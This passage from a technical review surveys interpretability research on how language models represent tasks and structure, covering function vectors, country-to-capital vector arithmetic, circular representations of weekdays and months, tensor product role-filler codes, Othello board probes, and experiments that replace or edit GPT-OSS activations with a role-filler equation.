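Later work complicates the idea of a single portable task vector. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different tokens of the prompt. The effective ones came mainly from the colons before each answer, so a usable representation of the task seems to appear only right before an answer. The method failed to produce working function vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models.

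*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that replacing the activations at one token never transferred a task to another prompt, even though a probe could identify the task from the activations with 100% accuracy. Replacing activations at several tokens together, about 30% of the way through the layers, transferred the task in 96% of cases. The result held in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, although transfer depended heavily on whether the number of tokens matched. The paper proposes that the model stores a task as a template for the output, spread over several positions. If so, function vectors still work because averaging over many prompts gathers the scattered information, and a vector taken from a single example should fail.

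*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector would be more like a blend of those examples than the name of a stored procedure.

### Turning Poland into Warsaw

A function vector triggers computation in later layers. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a more direct operation, in which adding a vector changes the model's prediction from a country to its capital. They applied GPT2-Medium's final output step to the residual stream after every layer, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped there. For a question about the capital of Poland, this word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the MLP in layer 19 added a vector.

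They saved the vector from the Poland question and used it to replace the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23 while the model continued a meaningless repeating list, "table mug free China". The next word would normally be "China", but with the replacement it was "Beijing".

Across all countries, the right capital became the top prediction in only 21.3% of cases, though its typical rank rose from about tenth to third. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries, perhaps because the model had not learned their capitals well. A similar vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense in 7.8%.

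The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations. The model didn't seem to use it when the answer was already in the prompt, since disabling some of the MLPs in those cases hurt performance relatively little. So the mechanism helps explain how a model recalls that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but not how it finds Bob's country in a story.

Such arithmetic may be weak partly because the vectors also contain irrelevant information, such as spelling. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested whether Athens − Greece + China lands nearest to Beijing in Llama-2-7b. With the raw activation vectors, such calculations were right 47% of the time. Passing the vectors through the combined weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings raised this to 80%. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for spelling changes such as coding − code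 + dance = dancing. In both cases, 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough.

Some relations can't be represented in any subspace by adding a fixed vector. If adding the same vector d turned "possible" into "impossible" and "impossible" back into "possible", d would have to equal −d, which is true only of the zero vector.

### Circles and curves

Each pattern so far has been one vector or a group of features that acts like one, but the weekday circle is two-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* proposes counting a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. By this criterion, latitude and longitude are two separate features, and dog breeds are many separate features, since a dog is normally only one breed. A circle can't be split in either way, because a point's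 horizontal position limits its vertical one.

On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues then moved the activation vector at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this affected the answer almost as much as copying the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the circle is not enough to do the task.

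The overwriting shows that models read the day from the circle, but not that they count forward by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't count this way. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to locate the inputs and the result at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month or the number of months with over 95% success. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. Yet probes found no reliable circle of months at that token until layers 22 to 25.

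Swaps between tasks are stronger evidence. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of the swaps from months to sums gave the expected number, counting answers that were too high by 100. These swaps also gave different numbers for month questions that share an answer, such as those with sums of 3 and 15, which both lead to March. The researchers had trained each subspace on a single task, so the training never rewarded these results.

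The model stores the sum on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A number's position on each circle is its remainder after division by the period, so 14 sits at position 0 on the circle with period 2 and at position 4 on those with periods 5 and 10. Longer periods distinguish it from 4 or 24. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, compute these positions for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The four tasks therefore share one quantity that can be changed, although steering it through the circles alone required scaling them to ten times their normal size.

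It is also unclear whether positions between two values mean anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average layer 28 vectors for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer, while moving in a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. They found the same contrast for months, letters and ages.

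*Spokes, not a Ring* repeated the experiment at layer 2 of the same model, and the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, which is close to the output, a position between two days may just blend the probabilities of two answers. Engels and colleagues had also found that "very late on Monday" moves the vector towards Tuesday. But clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and "notably dusty", which has nothing to do with time, moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a movement of equal size outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

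So the weekday subspace looks like a slot with seven possible values. Quantities with many ordered values may be represented differently. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* finds that the character count lies on a winding curve in a six-dimensional subspace. It argues that giving each of 150 counts its own direction would use too many dimensions, while a single line could not keep them distinct enough. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Attention heads detect the end of a line by rotating this curve against a similar one for line width, so that the two match when the count and the width differ by a certain amount. The values are still approximate, with probes typically off by about five characters.

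These cases make it hard to equate one direction with one variable. A slot can take up several dimensions, and the same quantity can change form as the model works, as when August becomes 8 and 14 becomes February. Someone who follows one direction through all the layers would lose track of the quantity.

### Reuse without arrangement

On the five tests, these patterns do best at taking different values and at being overwritten, as with Texas and California. It is less certain that operations treat all values alike, because places that are not states needed extra force. Merullo and colleagues offer a little evidence on unfamiliar inputs, though Ohio and Texas are hardly new to the model. They took a capital vector from a question about a country and applied it to US states, and the right city rose from about 17th place to fourth.

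These examples hardly apply the fourth test, that arrangement must matter. The Dallas prompt involves one state and the antonym prompt one word, so there is nothing to mix up. In "six months after August", order doesn't affect the answer, because 6 + 8 and 8 + 6 give the same sum. The list tasks come closest to applying the test, because "first" and "last" pick out different words. But the function vector only determines which position the model reads, and the order of the countries remains in their tokens' separate vectors.

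A sum of function vectors loses the order of the operations, just as a sum of word vectors loses the order of the words. Adding 3 to 5 and then doubling gives 16, while doubling first and then adding 3 gives 13. If each operation has one fixed vector, both procedures have the same sum. The French antonyms avoid this problem only because finding the opposite and translating usually lead to the same word in either order.

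## Storing several role and content pairs in one vector

Adding word vectors loses their arrangement, but a network can keep it by first multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its position. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out the mathematics, in a project that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A structure has roles, which are positions such as subject and object, and fillers, which are the contents of those positions, such as "cats" and "dogs". Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The result is a grid of numbers, or matrix, known as the tensor product f ⊗ r. The code for the whole structure, a tensor product representation (TPR), is the sum over all the pairs:

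M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

The matrix stays the same size however many pairs it holds. If each filler has 100 numbers and each role has 10, the matrix always has 1,000 entries, which a network can store as one long vector.

Unbinding gets a filler back out. For role rᵢ this takes a dual vector uᵢ, whose product with rᵢ (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is 1 and whose product with every other role is 0. Multiplying M by uᵢ then removes every filler except the one wanted:

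M uᵢ = f₁ (r₁ · uᵢ) + f₂ (r₂ · uᵢ) + … + fₙ (rₙ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

Smolensky proves that this recovers every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. They don't have to be at right angles. But at most 10 vectors can be linearly independent in a 10-dimensional space, so the number of dimensions limits how many fillers a network can recover exactly.

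### "Cats chase dogs" in four numbers

Take cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), and leave out the verb. The two sentences then have different matrices, although the plain sum cats + dogs is (1, 1) for both.

```
cats chase dogs

cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object        M
    1   1              0   0          1   1
    0   0      +       1  −1     =    1  −1

dogs chase cats

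dogs ⊗ subject     cats ⊗ object        M
    0   0              1  −1          1  −1
    1   1      +       0   0     =    1   1
```

The dual vector for the subject is (0.5, 0.5), because its dot product with (1, 1) is 1 and its dot product with (1, −1) is 0. Taking its dot product with each row of the first matrix gives (1, 0), the vector for cats. Doing the same with the second matrix gives (0, 1), the vector for dogs. The vector (0.5, −0.5) recovers the object in the same way.

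The first column of M is the subject's vector plus the object's, and the second is the subject's minus the object's, so neither column represents the subject alone. The dual vector just averages the two columns, which cancels the object's vector and leaves the subject's.

### When roles overlap

Now add a third role, destination = (1, 0), without adding a dimension. In "cats chase dogs towards other dogs", it contributes dogs ⊗ destination, and the subject now reads as (1, 0.5). That is cats plus half of the third filler. The same happens with any third filler f, because the product of (0.5, 0.5) with (1, 0) is 0.5:

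M u = cats + 0.5 f

Smolensky calls this leakage "intrusion", and engineers usually call it "crosstalk". No dual vector for the subject can avoid it, because the destination vector is half the subject vector plus half the object vector. Any vector orthogonal to both the object and destination vectors is therefore orthogonal to the subject vector too.

A network that picks the nearest noun would still output "cats". If dogs also fill a fourth role, place = (0, 1), the error grows and the subject reads as (1, 1), halfway between the two nouns.

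| Roles in use | Rows of M | Subject reads as |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, object | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Subject, object, destination | (1, 1) and (2, −1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Subject, object, destination, place | (1, 1) and (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

By this stage the code has lost information. A sentence with dogs as subject and object and cats as destination and place has the same matrix as the sentence in the last row, so no way of reading the matrix can tell the two sentences apart.

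Large networks have far more room. Smolensky calculates the average crosstalk between two roles when the role vectors have length 1 and random directions in N dimensions, and the network uses each role vector as its own dual. It is

√(2 / (π(N − 1)))

With 1,000 dimensions, the overlap between two roles is about 2.5%, so it takes roughly 40 pairs before the wrong fillers together match the right one in size. This estimate is low because it adds up the sizes of the errors, and in practice errors of opposite sign partly cancel. A TPR with overlapping roles gets gradually noisier as pairs are added, whereas a computer with 40 registers stores 40 items perfectly and has no room for another. Smolensky calls this gradual decline graceful saturation and counts it as an advantage. Because of the noise, a slot in such a code is an approximate variable.

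### The right roles

Tensor products don't solve the binding problem by themselves, because the result also depends on the choice of roles. Suppose a network stores the facts about Alice and Bob in one matrix with the roles "person" and "country". The sum is

(Alice + Bob) ⊗ person + (France + Thailand) ⊗ country

and it still doesn't determine where Bob lives. Smolensky describes the same failure with letters. If the roles are first and second position, the pairs "ab" and "cd" have the same combined code as "ad" and "cb". The remedy is to define a letter's role by its neighbour, so that "a" fills the role "before b".

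For Alice and Bob, the equivalent is to use each person as the role for their own country:

France ⊗ Alice + Thailand ⊗ Bob

Multiplying by Bob's dual vector now gives Thailand. This is possible because the tensor product treats its two vectors alike, so the same vector can be a filler in one pair and a role in another. (The binding IDs of Feng and Steinhardt work differently, by adding a tag to each vector.)

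Binding one filler to several roles at once, as in a phrase within a phrase, requires a very large vector. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) gives its size as d to the power k + 1, where k is the number of roles and d is the length of each original vector. If d is 100, one role needs 10,000 numbers and three roles need 100 million.

Vector symbolic architectures are codes that avoid this growth by keeping every combination the same length as its parts. Holographic reduced representations, for example, add up the N² entries of the tensor product in groups, leaving N numbers. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (2022) defines a series of codes that runs from holographic reduced representations to the full tensor product. The shorter codes can't do anything that the tensor product can't, since *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional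 Computing* (2023) shows that other binding operations are all linear functions of it. They also tend to need longer filler and role vectors. When *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) fitted different codes to small recurrent networks, 20 numbers per filler and role were enough for the tensor product, while multiplying the two vectors entry by entry took 60 to do about as well.

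*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets transformer attention as an approximate version of such a code. Keys act as roles, value vectors act as fillers, and a query retrieves the fillers whose roles match it. On this reading, a head whose keys overlap returns a mixture of fillers, much as the subject above came out as cats plus half of dogs.

### An Othello board with 64 roles

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for this kind of code in the Othello network, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games to predict legal moves. An Othello board suits the idea well because its 64 squares are natural roles, each with one of three fillers: empty, the current player's stone, or the opponent's stone.

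Ordinary linear probes treat the board as 192 separate directions, one for each square and filler. Each direction has 512 numbers, so the probes have 98,304 parameters in total, and nothing in them connects "my stone on D3" with "my stone on E6". Lee and colleagues instead trained a factorised probe with three parts:

1. a vector of 52 numbers for each square,
2. a vector of two numbers for each filler,
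3. a map that turns the network's activation vector h into a 52 × 2 binding matrix B.

The score for filler c on square s is r_s · (B f_c), and the probe picks the filler with the highest score. It reached 99% accuracy, the same as the linear probes, with only 56,582 parameters.

Most of that saving comes from removing a redundant direction for each square, not from shared structure. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the choice, so two directions per square are enough, which would already cut the linear probes to 65,536 parameters. The more interesting result is that 52 dimensions are enough for 64 squares. The square vectors can't be linearly independent in so small a space, so there is some crosstalk, but the probe still almost always picks the right one of three fillers.

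Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with the standard method of truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). With about as many parameters as the factorised probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate, and they needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%. This suggests that the factorised form captures something specific, though the comparison is a little uneven because the factorised probe was trained to predict the board, while truncated SVD only approximates the original probes' weights.

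The researchers then changed the board inside the network. To turn one of the player's stones into an opponent's stone, they replaced the old pair with the new one in the binding matrix:

ΔB = r_s ⊗ (f_opponent − f_mine)

The researchers converted this change back into a change in h and added it at every layer. Across 1,000 test positions, the network's predicted moves matched the rules for the altered board with almost no errors, even when several squares changed at once. But they tried a range of strengths for every position. The 192 plain directions also worked about as well.

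Multiplying out the factorised probe gives a direction for each square and filler. With 64 dimensions for squares, these directions matched the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly. This is expected because the factorised probe can then give every square its own dimension, which just rewrites the linear probes in another form. With 56 dimensions, there are too few for every square to have its own, but the similarity was still high.

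In the most revealing control, Lee and colleagues gave each of the 192 combinations an unrelated random vector and represented a board by adding up the 64 that applied. This artificial code has no shared square or filler vectors, yet a factorised probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy. So the accuracy alone is not evidence that the network shares anything between squares.

The learned square vectors are better evidence. In the probe trained on the real network, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the artificial code. Some of this geometry therefore comes from the typical patterns of stones in Othello games, and some from the network.

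Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself uses separate square and filler vectors. Another of their probes used separate vectors for rows and columns instead of squares and was also almost perfect. So the same activations fit two different sets of roles, and the researchers had to choose each set in advance.

### Four methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy applied the idea to sentences in language models. They assume that an activation vector h has the form

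h = W vec(M) + b

where vec(M) is the matrix M written out as one list, W is a learned matrix that converts it to the length of h, and b is a constant. From 77 occupations and five verbs they made 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". A small model called a tensor product encoder received only three pairs (actor as subject, see as verb, chef as object) and learned to reproduce the vector that a larger model computes for the sentence.

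For three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search, the encoder reproduced 90% to 94% of the variation in that vector (measured by R²). For three language models, it reproduced 64% to 74% of the variation in the vector at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for the language models because they weren't trained specifically to summarise a sentence in that vector.

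If the equation holds, it explains why several popular methods of studying networks work.

The king and queen analogy has a counterpart in sentences. Changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" changes h by

W vec((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

and everything else cancels, so the step is the same whatever the verb and object are. In the embedding model ModernBERT, steps for the same substitution in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. The steps that the encoder predicted were even closer to the real ones, at 0.94.

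A linear probe can unbind the subject's filler by approximately undoing W, multiplying by the subject's dual vector, and comparing the result with the known fillers. Zhang and McCoy calculated such probes without training them on labels. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the calculated subject probe was 99.7% accurate and a trained one was 99.9% accurate. The gap was wider for ModernBERT, where the calculated probe was 89.6% accurate and the trained one 99.3%.

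Sparse autoencoders express each activation vector as a combination of a few features chosen from many. According to the equation, a feature for "actor as subject" measures how strongly M contains that pair. The researchers built an autoencoder with one such feature for each possible pair. It reproduced 96% of the variation on average, though usually less than trained autoencoders. An autoencoder would list "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two features, without showing that they might share a part.

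For activation patching, Zhang and McCoy gave models the text "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and a second version about an actor. They computed the replacement activation by changing only the filler of the subject role, rather than copying it from the other run. The effects on the output were almost identical to those of ordinary patching at every layer and token, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

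The equation also accounts for some failures. Zhang and McCoy fitted encoders to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers. In these encoders, W compresses a matrix of 4,096 entries into a few hundred numbers, which can cause crosstalk even if the role vectors are independent. In one network that reversed lists, a trained probe identified the first number with only 58.7% accuracy, and the calculated probe reached 57.3%. The network still produced the right list more than 99.9% of the time when it worked from the encoder's approximation, so the approximation contained the information even though a linear probe couldn't fully separate it.

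### Would unrelated directions fit as well?

The close fits and high patching correlations are good evidence that the vectors for pairings combine by addition, but not that the pairings share parts. Zhang and McCoy's encoder could fit even a model that had an unrelated direction for every pairing, so that "chef as subject" had nothing in common with "chef as object". The encoder has at least 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles, so all 82 words and three roles can have linearly independent vectors. Their tensor products are then also independent, and W can map each of them to any vector. All four derivations would also work for such a model, because each one needs only a fixed vector for every pairing.

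A fairer test leaves some pairings out of the training data. Zhang and McCoy removed every sentence with any of seven nouns as subject or any of seven others as object. The encoder still saw each noun in the opposite position. On sentences with the missing pairings, it reproduced 95% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors, compared with 97% for other new sentences. Part of that score comes from the familiar words in the same sentence. But if a noun's directions as subject and as object were unrelated, the encoder would have had to guess at one of the two nouns in the sentence, and it would be hard to reach 95% that way.

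The same test gave more mixed results on the list networks. When the encoder's approximation included a missing pairing of number and position, the networks still produced the right output in 94% of cases on average. The worst network was right in 82% of these cases, down from nearly 100% on other lists.

Even shared parts don't mean that a network multiplies fillers by roles. If one attention head copies the subject through a matrix A and another copies the object through a matrix B, the residual stream receives

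A f_subject + B f_object

This fits the equation exactly, although neither head has used a role vector. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* allows for this. It treats the operations that build such codes as descriptions, which a network need not carry out as steps. A TPR describes the form of the stored vector, so finding one doesn't show how the network wrote the vector or which later parts read the fillers from it.

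The evidence for shared parts is weaker for the three language models than for the embedding models, because Zhang and McCoy didn't test the language models on missing pairings. McCoy and colleagues did run such tests on language models.

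## Replacing a language model's vectors with a role-filler equation

McCoy and colleagues fit the same kind of equation as Zhang and McCoy but test it more strictly. They replace a network's vectors with the equation's output and count how often the network still gives the right answer. They call the method DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations".

1. Choose a trained network and the vectors to explain. In a network that reads a list and writes it out backwards, this could be the single vector that passes from the reading half to the writing half.
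2. Decide what the fillers are and give each one a role. For a list, the fillers could be the letters and the roles their positions.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b until W vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b is as close as possible to the network's vector for the same input. The network itself doesn't change.
4. For new inputs, calculate the vector from the equation and give it to the rest of the network.
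5. Compute the share of inputs for which the network's whole output is right.

Step 3 does not use the network's answers, whereas DAS learns the directions that best produce the desired output and therefore exaggerates their effects.

The closeness of the equation's vectors to the model's would be hard to interpret alone. Zhang and McCoy's encoders for small recurrent networks missed 6% of the variation in the vectors on average, yet the networks still produced almost every list correctly.

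The method can easily fail, because the equation only adds up separate contributions. If the roles count positions from the left, for example, the vectors for four lists must satisfy

QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

since everything on the left cancels except V in first place, M in second and Z in third. A network could store lists in countless ways that break this rule.

### Lists of letters

McCoy and colleagues first tried the method on small networks that handle lists of up to six letters. They compared five sets of roles, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

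| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third | fourth |
| From the right | fourth-last | third-last | second-last | last |
| From both ends | first and fourth-last | second and third-last | third and second-last | fourth and last |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The bag of words gives every letter the same role, so it amounts to a sum of letter vectors. It is the null hypothesis that a network stores which letters are present but not their order.

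Ten recurrent networks learned to reverse lists perfectly. When the researchers replaced the networks' vectors using both-ends roles, every network still got at least 99.98% of lists right. Roles based on position from the right worked nearly as well, while roles based on position from the left worked poorly, which makes sense because the reversed list starts with the last letter.

The researchers then trained multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks, standard transformers and a modified transformer on three tasks. The tasks were to copy a list, reverse it, and interleave it from the two ends, which turns QMZVR into QRMVZ. In a standard transformer each letter has its own vector, so no vector needs to hold more than one pair. The second half of the modified transformer receives only the first letter's vector, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

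With both-ends roles, accuracy averaged above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. The bag of words did badly in all twelve. But it fitted reasonably well when the researchers trained the same types of network to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. So whether the method finds order depends on the network's task.

Nor does success depend simply on having more numbers to adjust. There are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 both-ends roles, but the both-ends roles always fitted better. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because neighbour roles can't distinguish a few lists, such as AAABAA and AABAAA.)

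Earlier versions of the method had more mixed results. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* applied one to recurrent networks that repeat lists of digits. Both-ends roles fitted a network that read from left to right with over 99% accuracy, and only roles based on tree positions fitted a network that combined digits in a tree. But none of the six schemes fitted a network that read each list in both directions. That network was also worse at its task, with 83% accuracy, so it may never have learned a consistent code. For four sentence encoders of the time, a bag of words did nearly as well as structured roles on most tests.

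In all this work the researchers had to guess the roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) had a second network learn them. They studied a recurrent network that turns commands such as "jump opposite left" into a series of actions (turn left, turn left, jump). The learned roles reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 44% for the best hand-made scheme, which was based on neighbours.

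The role-learning network could give a word a mixture of roles, and the mixture might carry extra information. So Soulos and colleagues assigned each word only its strongest role and fitted the equation again, which still gave 92.4%. They could then write rules that predicted most of what the role-learning network did, and the rules worked equally well on new commands.

### Full stops in seven language models

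A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the earliest token that can receive information from every word. They took it from five depths in each of seven models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

To find out what these vectors contain, the researchers trained separate decoders, small transformers that try to reproduce the preceding text from the full stop's vector alone. A single wrong word counted as a failure. The decoders always reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." They typically succeeded more than 85% of the time on lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% of the time on sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer."

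The researchers then gave the decoders vectors from the equation. With the roles subject, verb and object, the decoders were again always right about the simple sentences. With both-ends roles, they did about as well on lists as they had with the models' own vectors. They did much worse with roles based on the preceding noun, even though there were 301 of those roles and only 12 both-ends roles.

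For the complex sentences, both-ends roles also worked much better than grammatical ones, such as "adjective describing the subject of the main verb". The decoders had to reproduce the words in order, which might have favoured both-ends roles, but these roles still fitted best when the researchers trained new decoders to write out a grammatical analysis. The full stop's vector seems to encode mainly each word's position.

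### Vectors that work better than the originals

On complex sentences, the decoders were often more accurate with the equation's vectors than with the vectors they were trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the language model follows the role-filler structure only roughly. They argue that a decoder learns to rely on that structure and makes mistakes where the model's vectors depart from it, whereas vectors produced by the equation follow it exactly. They take this as support for their view that networks are symbolic only in the limit.

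The improvement is good evidence that the decoders read an additive code, because they were never trained on the equation's vectors. It is weaker evidence about the ways the model's own vectors depart from the equation. The researchers give the equation the right words and positions, so it can restore a word that the model's own vector had nearly lost. Fitting the equation to many sentences also averages out anything else in the full stop's vector, such as predictions about the next sentence. Some of this may be noise, but some may be information that the language model needs and the decoder doesn't.

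Like any probe, a decoder shows only that the full stop contains the sentence, not that the language model uses it.

### Replacing everything GPT-OSS has read

The main experiment therefore left the answering to the language model. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b six kinds of problem:

- sums such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, with four conclusions to choose from
- short Python programs whose output it had to predict
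- sentences to put into the passive
- sentences to put into the present tense
- statements to turn into yes/no questions

Each Python program defined two functions and two lists, x and y, then applied one function to one list, so the model had to track what each name stood for. GPT-OSS was right on 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of each of the others.

The researchers then replaced the model's vectors for every token of the problem, at all 25 layers. They kept the model's own vectors only for the fixed instructions and examples that opened every prompt. The model had to write its answer from the equation's vectors, without any of its own processing of the problem.

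The best scheme assumed that every token's vector holds that token and all earlier ones, and that each role names two positions, the stored token's and that of the vector holding it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains "spy" with a role that means roughly "subject noun, recorded at the object noun". Roles that named only the stored token's position were not enough. With the two-position roles, accuracy on every task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

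For each task, the researchers wrote a parsing program that decided which noun was the subject or which list a letter belonged to before the equation was applied. In arithmetic, the roles also included whether a number was negative and which operators had come before it. The experiment therefore shows that a simple equation can describe the model's vectors once a program has worked out the structure of the problem, but not that such a simple equation could work out the structure.

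The equation also has no term for the product of two numbers. In 7 + −6 × 3, it adds a contribution for 6 to a contribution for 3, so the model presumably does the multiplication later, while it writes the answer. The equation describes the problem as the model stores it before solving it.

### Moving "clever" to another noun

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, one can change one pair without changing the others. Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit and called it "constituent surgery". To replace "spy" with "astronaut", researchers subtract the equation's vector for "spy" as subject from the network's own vector, then add the equation's vector for "astronaut" as subject. The edit slightly changes every number in the network's vector, so it doesn't require "spy" to be stored in particular numbers.

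An edit can also keep the filler and change its role. McCoy and colleagues started with "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", subtracted "clever" as an adjective of the subject and added it as an adjective of the object. GPT-OSS then answered as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This edit can test whether arrangement matters, which replacing Texas with California could not, because the two sentences differ only in the order of their words.

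In GPT-OSS, making one such change means editing the vectors at every layer for every token from "spy" to the full stop, because every later token is supposed to hold a record of "spy". The researchers tried 31 kinds of change across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum | 97.8% |
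| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Replace a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to the other | 95% |
| Apply the other function | 95% |
| Apply the function to the other list | 96% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the runner" | 89.2% |
| Move a clause such as "who helped the poet" | 95.8% |

For example, the model should give −14 for −2 + 3 × −4, and −34 after an edit that changes the 3 to an 8. Moving a clause could also require changing one of its verbs from singular to plural.

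McCoy and colleagues think the failures suggest that GPT-OSS doesn't treat its internal symbols exactly as a symbol system would. But an edit can also fail because the equation describes a pair inaccurately, and the average doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

The researchers also repeated the changes while editing only the token concerned. Replacing a filler this way worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less often. They infer that the model stores a word's identity mostly at its own token but spreads the structure over many tokens. This fits how attention works. The model can write "astronaut" in its answer by copying from the edited token, but to attach "clever" to "lawyer" it may also draw on the vectors at "doctor", "lawyer" and later tokens, which still hold the old arrangement unless they are edited too.

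An adjective's role might be only its place in the word order. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared two changes that both move "popular" from fifth place to eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian."

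The vectors that make the first change almost never made the second, although they should have if the edit only shifted "popular" by three places. In sentences like these, with phrases such as "behind the tutor", the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the other sentence's edit at most 7%. The gap was smaller for clauses such as "who the professor stops", where the right edit worked at least 98% of the time and the wrong one up to 61%. So the roles in GPT-OSS depend on grammar, but apparently not only on grammar.

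### Pairs that the equation has never seen

Replacements and edits could succeed even if the model used an unrelated direction for every pairing of word and role. The close fits that Zhang and McCoy found have the same limitation. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairings out of the fit, as Zhang and McCoy had done for embedding models, and tested examples with increasing numbers of the missing pairings.

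Suppose the equation was fitted without any examples of A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, and now has to represent A M C D Q W. Even if the network had an unrelated direction for every pairing of letter and place, the equation could still place M, Q and W correctly. Random guessing would then put A, C and D in the right places one time in six, since there are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them. In general, the baseline for n missing pairings is 1/n!. With one missing pairing, only one place is left and the baseline is 100%, so the test is informative only with two or more.

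The ordinary fit often fails this test even when the network's code has common parts, because nothing in the fitting procedure favors solutions that use them. The researchers therefore added a penalty that makes the fit use as few dimensions as possible for its filler and role vectors. The table gives results on the same examples they used to choose the penalty's strength.

| Vectors | Missing pairings | Baseline | No penalty | Best penalty |
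|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, Python | 2 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, three grammar tasks | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3, full stops | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, full stops | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| OLMo 2, full stops | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |

The final tests used different missing pairings and showed the same pattern. GPT-OSS was well above the baseline on every task except arithmetic. The full-stop vectors of all seven language models were well above it too, except for some taken from the first layer. Among the letter networks, the only exception was the standard transformer on the interleaving task.

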